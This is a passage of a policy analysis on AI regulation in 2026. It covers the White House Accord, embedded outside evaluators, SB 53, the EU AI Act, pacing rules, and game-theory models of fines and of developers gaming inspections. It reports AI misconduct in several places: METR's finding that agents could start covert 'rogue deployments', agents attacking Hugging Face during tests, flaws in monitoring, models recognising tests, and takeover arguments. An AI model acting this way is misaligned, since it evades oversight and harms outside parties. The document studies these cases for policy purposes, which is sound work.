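In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave two commercial reasons for caution: people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and developers want to avoid liability for the harm their models cause. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that "massive product-liability exposure" makes new regulation unnecessary. If they are right, part of developers' restraint is due to existing law. The record of 2026 therefore cannot show what developers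 would do if they faced no legal risk.

Public pressure and the prospect of new laws are harder to separate from the incidents. In a September poll reported by AP, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that his company did not need to wait for legislation to start reassuring the public. He also welcomed a federal framework, so his statement fits both sincere concern for safety and a wish to influence the coming law.

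Anthropic's latest delay is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, points out that only Anthropic's own documents establish the original and new dates. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin.

The post gives one reason to believe there was a delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the IPO prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Securities law therefore makes a voluntary safety measure more credible.

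Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The calculation above would predict this difference, because a long wait puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too.

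### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four measures:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into technical systems.
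- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord mentions alignment but sets no standard for it, and it has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that turning its measures into law may make sense as the technology develops. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

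On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an announced process for monitoring alignment by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

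On this timetable, companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to decide what standards the auditors will apply. Each company could then write standards that its controls already meet. The signatories have agreed to meet to develop common standards and best practices, which could reduce this problem, but they would still write the standards themselves.

#### Could the FTC enforce it?

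The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it may have grounds to punish signatories that break their public promises to adopt the Accord's measures.

FTC enforcement would work best for promises that are easy to check, such as hiring an auditor or setting up a board committee. The FTC would have a harder time proving that a company's controls were not "robust", because the Accord does not define the word. Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide.

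The FTC also has much less to enforce once a company has openly withdrawn a promise. After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, for example, nobody could reasonably have believed that the company was still bound by it. A deception case would have to concern what Anthropic said or did before then.

Cato considers the Accord's flexibility an advantage because companies can choose their own auditors, avoiding the problems of government licensing, and both sides can adapt as models change. The previous section described the opposite worry, that unlicensed auditors would compete by being less demanding.

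Cato mainly worries that the government might enforce the Accord arbitrarily. The Accord does not specify what sanctions officials can impose, or whether a company that passes its audit is safe from legal action. Cato cites the administration's dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon as evidence that officials could abuse this discretion. A statute could reduce the danger by listing the sanctions and giving companies a way to challenge them.

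### What outside evaluators have published

Some outside evaluators were already working before the Accord. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access voluntarily. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

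METR published this conclusion before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Voluntary access therefore produced a relevant warning in time, but it did not oblige the companies to respond.

METR also made concessions to get this access. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

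Evaluators have nonetheless published criticism of a company that cooperated with them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Evaluators get closer access when they are embedded in a company. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had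 not verified the fixes.

The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. The pilot therefore helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, but legislators learned much less than OpenAI did about how serious the weaknesses had been.

Anthropic later agreed to more open terms, described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may then say what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

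Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Those on the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

METR has also published a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, and METR said some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were missing from the public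 version.

Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI progress had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders could therefore compare Anthropic's conduct with its policy, but Anthropic writes the policy and decides how to respond.

Another difficulty is whether evaluators are independent of the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Accord requires the outside auditor to be "independent", but the word could cover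 quite different relationships if nobody defines it.

### The Accord and binding law

The table compares the Accord with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which are both in force.

| | White House Accord | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that decline to take part | Owe nothing | Must comply if the law covers them | Must comply; only the Code of Practice is optional |
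| Outside access | An auditor the company chooses, with unspecified access | None required; developers disclose any use of outside assessors | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or through experts |
| Penalties | None in the text; possible FTC action over broken promises | Up to $1 million for each violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection from unilateral change | None in the text | A developer can rewrite its framework but not the law | A provider can revise its own risk criteria but not the Act |

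The Accord's incomplete coverage may matter more later than it does now. Several of the largest American developers have signed, but Cato points out that a new company could reach the frontier without signing. Courts might eventually treat the Accord as the normal standard of care and hold a careless non-signatory to it, but that would take time and probably require a lawsuit after some harm had occurred.

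The Accord compares most favorably with SB 53 on outside access. Every signatory has agreed to use an independent assessor, while SB 53 lets a developer rely entirely on its own staff. Anthropic has given METR more access than the Accord requires. Self-regulation has produced some kinds of oversight sooner than California law has, but another developer could give its evaluators much less access and still claim to comply with the Accord.

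The penalties in SB 53 are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the law gives California's attorney general a specific violation to prosecute, whereas the FTC would first have to show that breaking a vague promise was deceptive.

SB 53 also protects only partly against unilateral changes by developers, because it holds them to frameworks they write themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate the law. Anthropic also revises that policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months after version 3.0.

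Binding rules do not always last longer than voluntary ones. A later administration revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled that year's voluntary commitments. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute such as SB 53 takes a vote of the legislature.

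## Does regulation lead to more alignment work or less?

A developer can obey a new law without doing any more alignment research. It might do less if the law rewards something that only looks like alignment. The effect depends on what the law rewards and how well officials can tell good work from bad.

### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two competing developers, firms A and B, each choose between full and thin alignment work. Full work includes looking for failures that the usual tests miss, while thin work does just enough to keep customers happy. The table shows invented profits, with firm A's listed first.

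| | Firm B does full work | Firm B does thin work |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A does full work | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Firm A does thin work | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each firm earns 6 if both do full work, but 4 if both do thin work, because accidents then damage trust in the whole industry. A firm that does thin work while its rival does full work can release models sooner and win customers. Thin work earns 2 more whatever the rival does, so both firms choose it and end up worse off than if both had done full work.

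Now suppose a law imposes a fine *F* for thin work. Inspectors catch thin work with probability *q*, and they wrongly fine full work with probability *f*. If the rival does full work, a firm prefers full work when

6 − *fF* > 8 − *qF*, which simplifies to (*q* − *f*)*F* > 2.

The condition is the same if the rival does thin work, because 2 − *fF* must then exceed 4 − *qF*.

With a fine of 5, *q* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, the left side is 2.5 and the law succeeds. Both firms do full work, and each earns 5.5 after expected fines, up from 4 without the law. If *f* rises to 0.3, the left side falls to 1.5 and the law fails. Both firms go back to thin work, and each earns 1 after expected fines of 3.

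Better measurement can therefore make the law effective without changing the fine. A legislature could raise the fine instead, but with *f* at 0.3 the fine would have to exceed 6.67. At 7, both firms would do full work, but wrongful fines would cost each of them 2.1 on average, leaving 3.9, slightly less than they earned with no law. Careful developers would then have as much reason to oppose the law as careless ones. If inspectors fined full and thin work equally often, no fine would be large enough to make firms do full work.

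### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even with perfect measurement, a rule can reduce alignment work if it applies to the wrong company. The model by Laufer and colleagues, mentioned at the start, has a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose AI system, and a "specialist" that adapts it to a use such as medical screening. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
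2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the system and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the system and can make it safer.
5. The companies share the revenue. If either has refused to take part, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, the generalist brings safety to *x*, and the specialist then raises it to *y*. With suitable constants, the generalist earns 2*y* − *x*² and the specialist earns 2*y* − (*y* − *x*)².

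Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety, for a total of 2, and earns 3. If the regulator requires only the specialist to ensure that the product reaches 1.8, the generalist can stop working on safety, because the specialist must bring the product up to 1.8 anyway. The generalist's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's safety (*x*) | Final safety (*y*) | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
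|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 for the specialist | 0.55 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 |
| 1.5 for the generalist, 3 for the specialist | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety in this example, but the generalist takes all the profit. If both companies must meet a minimum standard, safety rises and each earns more than it would without regulation.

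Both companies gain from the rule because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the extra revenue, so on its own it adds too little. Each would add more if it could rely on the other to do the same. The rule lets them make that commitment, as a well-measured fine does in the two-firm game.

Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in a numerical example with three specialists. A minimum safety level of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses, and adding a minimum of 0.8 for the generalist prevented this. They show that a weak rule can lower safety in a wide range of cases, as long as the generalist would have invested in safety without the rule and the specialist makes a profit.

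In AI, the generalist is the frontier developer. A law that required companies supplying chatbots to hospitals to test them for deception, but required nothing of the developer, could lead the developer to leave the problem to those companies. Most of the laws and bills described earlier avoid this mistake because they regulate the developer directly. But the model assumes that the regulator measures safety without error, so even a rule that applies to the developer needs accurate tests.

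### A law that demanded missing technology

The companies in this model know how to reach the minimum, but in 1970 the US Congress set limits on car exhaust that carmakers could not yet meet. Lawyers call this a technology-forcing law because it is meant to make an industry develop better technology.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in three pollutants within six years.

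| Pollutant | Original deadline (model year) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | Full limit took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | Full limit took effect in 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Congress allowed two and a half times the original limit from 1981; the original limit arrived in the mid-1990s |

In 1972 the carmakers asked for an extra year to meet the law's emissions limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused, but a federal appeals court told it to reconsider. In April 1973 the EPA granted the delay but set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California. Most new American cars for 1975 had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. Carmakers met the original limits years late, but the law still changed the technology in almost every new car.

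Several things made the threat credible. A carmaker could not sell a model without a certificate that it met the limits, and the penalty was up to $10,000 a car, more than most cars cost. The EPA could grant only a one-year delay, and only Congress could grant a longer one. Honda also showed that a different kind of engine could meet the 1975 limits, which made it harder for other companies to claim that the limits were impossible to meet.

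Few people believed that the government would shut down the car industry, though. The interim limits were a more believable threat, because carmakers had a realistic way to meet them. Leaded petrol ruins catalytic converters, and no carmaker could make unleaded petrol widely available on its own, so the EPA required larger filling stations to sell it from 1974.

The analogy with alignment fails in at least two ways. Engineers had been building catalytic converters since the 1950s, so the law pushed companies to finish and install something that already worked in principle. Nobody has a comparable prototype for reliably aligning the most capable AI systems. The engineers' target was also stable, whereas an alignment method that works on this year's model may fail on a more capable one next year.

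Emissions were also much easier to measure than alignment is. A tester could run a car and weigh what came out of the exhaust. Volkswagen later cheated on such tests with software that detected when a car was being tested, which regulators exposed in 2015. Someone had to write that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

A missed deadline meant more years of dirty air, which harmed people but did not prevent a later cleanup. Loss of control over a powerful AI system might be irreversible. Missing a deadline would then be acceptable only if the law also stopped developers from releasing or using the system in the meantime.

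Interim limits are still a useful precedent because a regulator could first limit failures that researchers already know how to measure and reduce, such as sycophancy, and tighten the limits as methods improve. These limits would push developers to adopt existing alignment methods but might do little to produce new ones for harder failures.

### Paying for new methods of oversight

Someone also has to pay for better tests. A developer that does superficial alignment work benefits from poor tests. One that does thorough work would gain from better tests, but it has less reason to fund them because its rivals could use them for free.

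*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators that compete for their business. Clark works at Anthropic, and the two first published the idea in 2019. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It would then license regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome, and audit them.

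Private regulators would have more power than the independent verification organisations in recent bills. Besides testing, private regulators could write requirements for their clients and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent new technology too. For example, a regulator of banks might build AI tools that continually sample a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark argue that such tools are essential but that governments are unlikely to build them.

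A private regulator could spread the cost of research across the developers that hire it. If a better test for deception costs $100 million to develop, a single developer may not want to pay for it alone. A regulator with ten clients could recover the cost by charging each $10 million. It could also seek licences in several countries and sell the same test there.

Competition between regulators would improve some parts of measurement more than others. In the two-firm game, a careful developer would pay for a regulator with a low *f*, because wrongful fines cost it money. Cutting *f* from 0.3 to 0.1 is enough to make the example law work. But a careless developer would prefer a regulator with a low *q*, one that rarely catches thin work. The government therefore has to keep *q* high by withdrawing licences from lenient regulators.

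A government can judge private regulators more easily when failures are common. If one regulator's customers let through twice as much fraud as others, officials will notice. With loss of control, there might be no catastrophes to compare until it was too late, so the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every case.

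Anthropic's draft bill resembles part of this proposal. CNA reports that the bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

### Pacing rules

Fines and standards reward good alignment work. A pacing rule can also encourage it, because a researcher who is barred from working on the next model's capabilities this month gives up less by working on its safety.

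*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction can build AI systems above a specified capability level. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* excludes rules that only delay public release, because developers can keep making their models more capable in the meantime.

#### A waiting period

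Amodei proposed two pacing rules in November 2026. The first, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to help build later frontier models. The developer could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

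A simple model shows why the comparison fits. Suppose the next model needs 360 days of research at the current speed, and the new model would make research *s* times faster. Without a wait, the work takes 360/*s* days. With a wait of *w* days, research continues at the old speed until the wait ends, so the work takes

*w* + (360 − *w*)/*s* days.

The wait therefore delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

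| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 288 days | 291 days | 306 days |
| 2 times | 180 days | 187 days | 225 days |
| 10 times | 36 days | 49 days | 117 days |

The rule has little effect while AI helps researchers only modestly. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a 90-day wait more than triples the time to the next model. The 14-day wait that Anthropic now imposes on itself would add much less delay.

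The exemption for safety work could increase alignment research directly, because during the wait developers could use their best model for alignment research but not to build its successor. But they would have a reason to label borderline work as safety, so a law would have to give someone else the job of deciding what counts as safety work.

#### Tying capability to safeguards

Amodei's second rule would block a developer from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to limits on computing power and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds. He does not propose any numbers.

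This rule gives developers the strongest reason to do alignment work, because they could not build or sell a more capable model without it. In the two-firm game, the penalty *F* would be the profit lost on the blocked model. If that were 50, full alignment work would pay even if inspectors were only slightly more likely to block a careless firm than a careful one. But inspectors' mistakes would also cost more. A 10% chance of being wrongly blocked would cost a careful firm, on average, 5 of its 6 in profit.

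The agency would also have to decide how much extra safety matches a given gain in capability, and no common unit exists for comparing them.

#### The SAFE AI Act's bounds

Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address pacing directly. Under the draft, CAISI could require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

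Limits on computing power and limits on capabilities could affect alignment differently. Officials can measure computing power, so limits on it are easier to enforce. But alignment research needs computing power too. Unless the rule exempts that research, a developer short of computing power might cut alignment work first, because it brings in less money than a more capable model would.

#### Would developers use the time for alignment?

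In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a delay alone does not make developers work on alignment. They could spend the time on new products, or on ideas for making models more capable once the delay ends.

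Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that a delay can lead a company to move people to safety work. Diario TI reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will join them, including leaders of capability work. But Anthropic chose to delay its next model partly to work on alignment, and a company forced to delay might use the time differently.

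Pacing is also harder to sustain if the law doesn't cover some competitors. Suppose the rival in the two-firm game is a foreign firm that does thin work and never pays a fine. With *F* = 5, *q* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, the domestic firm still prefers full work, which earns it 1.5, to thin work, which earns it 1. But it earned 4 before the law, so it has good reason to lobby for repeal.

A country that slows its own developers may lose less of its lead in practice, because foreign developers learn from the leaders they are chasing. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, a country could slow its own developers for a while without an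 international agreement.

### Rules that come too early

The strongest reason for caution is that officials may write rules before anyone knows what works. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation, or premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress.

Karnofsky's reason is that nobody can collect good evidence about systems that don't exist yet. A nuclear regulator studies a limited set of ways a reactor core might be damaged. AI could cause many more kinds of harm, and the evidence needed to measure some of them may become available only after dangerous systems exist. Judging from other industries, he thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop.

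He does not conclude that governments should wait that long. He wants companies to publish their safety practices while they are still rough and improve them as problems appear, as they would with early versions of a product. Governments could encourage this, and critics could ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it answers the questions it has left open.

In the two-firm game, a law is premature if *f* is close to *q*, because the fine then takes money from both firms and leads neither to do more alignment work. A detailed standard could also make things worse by steering researchers towards a method that turns out not to work, especially if changing the standard takes a new vote in Congress.

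Karnofsky's warning applies less to a 90-day wait, which does not require a reliable alignment test, though someone must decide which models are capable enough to trigger it. The warning applies much more to a rule tying capability to safeguards, because that rule depends on measuring both. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take a middle position. They want the US to prepare for pacing now through measures that would do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated.

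Karnofsky said there were no real cases of the AI systems people feared, but in 2026 developers had several incidents to study. These incidents support reporting rules and limits on known failures more than they support a complete alignment standard. Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", which could answer part of the objection if the agency has enough expertise to make good revisions.

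Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of a video start-up, raises another objection to giving an agency that power. Freedom Bunker reports him as saying that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. An agency that can revise its rules quickly can also revise them badly, or in favour of companies it depends on for advice. Allowing appeals and publishing the reasons for its decisions would help, but would also slow the agency down.

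### From research to paperwork

A law can also reduce alignment research by taking up researchers' time. Suppose a developer has 100 alignment researchers, and a new law requires reports that take up 20 of them full time. If the law also leads the developer to hire 30 more, the developer will have 10 more people doing research than before. If the developer cannot find anyone to hire, it will have 20 fewer.

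The loss is smaller if lawyers and other staff write most of the reports. Some of the work is also research. A developer that has to report how often its model deceives people must first measure this, and the result may show its researchers what to fix. Reports that repeat known information in a new format don't have this benefit.

A more serious danger is that developers become good at passing inspections. Mowshowitz worries that any developer could game the risk reports Amodei wants to require. He says Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 shows that the company will, if necessary, write one submission for the law and another "for real".

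The two-firm game shows how a law could create this behaviour. Suppose a firm can do thin work and also spend 1 on preparing for inspections, so that inspectors fine it only as often as a careful firm. With a fine of 5, *q* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, and a rival that does full work, its expected profits are:

- **Full work:** 6 − 0.5 = 5.5
- **Thin work:** 8 − 3 = 5
- **Thin work with preparation:** 8 − 1 − 0.5 = 6.5

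The law makes both firms pay for the preparation, which neither would do otherwise. Each then earns 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, less than before the law, and neither does more alignment work.

The law works again if inspectors detect thin work often enough despite the preparation. Let *g* be the chance that they fine a firm that does thin work and prepares for inspections. Full work is the better choice when 6 − *fF* > 7 − *gF*, or (*g* − *f*)*F* > 1. In the example, *g* must be above 0.3. Unannounced tests, evaluators with access to internal records and protection for staff who report misconduct could all raise *g* without requiring researchers to write another report.

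## When does progress on one reduce the need for the other?

If alignment and regulation are ever substitutes, it should be in one of two limiting cases. In the first, any developer can make a model do exactly what the developer intends, at almost no cost. In the second, a government can stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

The illustrative formulas give different results for perfect alignment, and which one fits depends on the harm. If alignment (*a*) and regulation (*r*) are independent layers, safety is *S* = *a* + *r* − *ar*. Perfect alignment then brings *S* to 1 whatever the level of regulation, so regulation adds nothing. If regulation works by making firms apply alignment (*S* = *ar*), perfect alignment leaves *S* equal to *r*, and safety depends entirely on regulation.

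### If alignment were reliable and cheap

Some rules are needed only because developers cannot predict what their models will do. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, call for scientifically based research protocols after AI tests led to attacks on Hugging Face and government websites. They attribute the danger mainly to the unsolved problem of alignment. If agents reliably respected the limits of a test, these protocols would have much less to prevent.

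| Rule | What would be left of its purpose |
|---|---|
| Protocols for containing agents during tests | Little |
| Reports of models deceiving their developers | Little, as there would be few incidents to report |
| Tests of whether a model resists shutdown | Confirming that the developer had used the methods |
| A ban on long-term planning agents | Preventing misuse, but not loss of control |
| Protection of models from theft | Almost all of it, since a thief could cheaply realign the model to serve the thief |
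| Tests for weapons capabilities | Much of it, since a developer might not make its model refuse dangerous requests |

The speed of alignment methods matters as well as their reliability. In the two-firm game, both firms did limited alignment work because it let them release models sooner. If full alignment work took no longer, they would do it without the threat of a fine. Faster methods would therefore replace some of the incentive the law provides, at least for firms that want their models to be safe.

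### The single unaligned developer

A firm might still not use the methods. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argued in 2023 that this possibility makes alignment insufficient. Its argument concerns a takeover by a superintelligent AI:

1. People are safe only if nobody ever builds a powerful unaligned AI. One developer's safe system does not stop another developer from building a dangerous one.
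2. An aligned superintelligence could stop everyone else by force, for example by destroying the world's AI chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this a "pivotal act". The leading developers do not seem to be planning one.
3. Without a pivotal act, states must keep unsafe developers away from advanced AI even after researchers have solved alignment.
4. A state that can keep almost everyone away from advanced AI can also keep everyone away, which would prevent a takeover without alignment.

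The post concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation. Industry can pay for alignment and should have to prove that its systems are safe.

The first step is stronger when many developers can build such systems. If each has a 5% chance of not using the methods, the chance that at least one does not is 40% with 10 developers and 92% with 50. Cheaper methods help, but even if they cut each developer's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one of 50 does not use them is still about 40%.

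One commenter replied that an aligned system could help detect and stop unaligned ones, which would make the world much safer even if some risk remained. The post's author answered that only a state could legally prevent people from building AI, because doing so would usually be against their will. Stopping systems that already exist depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and the author expects it is not.

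Amodei is more hopeful about defence, and expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones. But Barak thinks developers will quickly lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz says that Barak's approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. So this defence seems to need regulation too.

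The 2023 argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps. A law could bar most developers but exempt a few that officials consider safe. People would then be safe only if the law stopped the others (probability *r*) and the exempt developers kept control of their own systems (probability *a*). This is the case *S* = *ar*, in which alignment and regulation are complements.

The post's claim that alignment would not reduce the risk therefore holds only if the law exempts nobody or is certain to fail against the developers it covers. A ban without exemptions would need the same means of detection but face much stronger opposition, because it would also stop the richest developers.

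### Systems that faithfully serve a harmful owner

An aligned system can also do harm by doing what it is told. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that alignment methods work for whatever values are chosen by whoever applies them. The same method can stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing a massacre.

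Because every form of alignment suppresses some output, they use a narrow definition of misuse. It covers uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge what was done. The two groups they worry about most are governments and the companies that train the models. Each can intervene at three stages:

- **Before training.** A censor can remove topics from the training data. This takes the most money and skill but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later.
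- **After training.** A censor can choose the examples, raters or written principles that shape the model's answers. The changes persist, though others can sometimes undo them.
- **In use.** A censor can add hidden instructions or a filter. This is cheap and quick, but leaves the model's knowledge intact.

Developers in China filter keywords from training data, and the regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese model replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

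Companies can do this without a government. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, and the model's tone soon changed. Some of the new instructions also led it to praise Hitler, so the control was far from precise. Better alignment methods might have given Musk what he wanted without the side effects, which worries Ball and Hackemann.

Ball and Hackemann consider two opposite objections. The first is that alignment research should stop. A libertarian might say that adults are entitled to whatever information they ask for, and that Microsoft does not check every Word document for harmful content. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) protect freedom much as VPNs do under a repressive government. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, that criminals would find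 unprotected models useful, and that misalignment becomes more dangerous as systems act with less supervision.

The other objection is that they exaggerate the risk, because governments can censor AI by banning models outright and courts in liberal democracies protect free speech. They answer that legal protection requires a strong rule of law and a state able to enforce it. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship but might protect a company that manipulated its own model.

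The paper shows that alignment methods are useful to censors, but not how much censors would gain from further research. Hidden instructions are already easy to write, and governments censored search engines long before chatbots existed. The paper's clearest lesson for regulation is that laws can either protect users from manipulation or demand censorship. As models become more obedient, both kinds of law become more valuable, though censorship laws may do so only for the governments that wrote them.

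LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a protective rule under which Congress would bar the executive branch from using certain AI in designated areas until the president submitted a detailed plan and Congress approved it. This rule would matter more if alignment succeeded, because a perfectly obedient system would carry out abusive orders that a human official might refuse.

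### Harms to outsiders

Many harms occur without malice. Suppose a factory owner's AI agent finds a process that saves $10 million a year but causes $30 million of pollution damage in a nearby town. If the owner wants the savings, an agent aligned with the owner adopts the process. A law that makes the factory pay for the damage changes what the owner wants, which gives the agent a reason to reject the process.

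In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Reliable alignment would make this kind of liability work better by making fault easier to prove. If agents did only what people intended, a harmful action would usually be something a person had requested or carelessly allowed.

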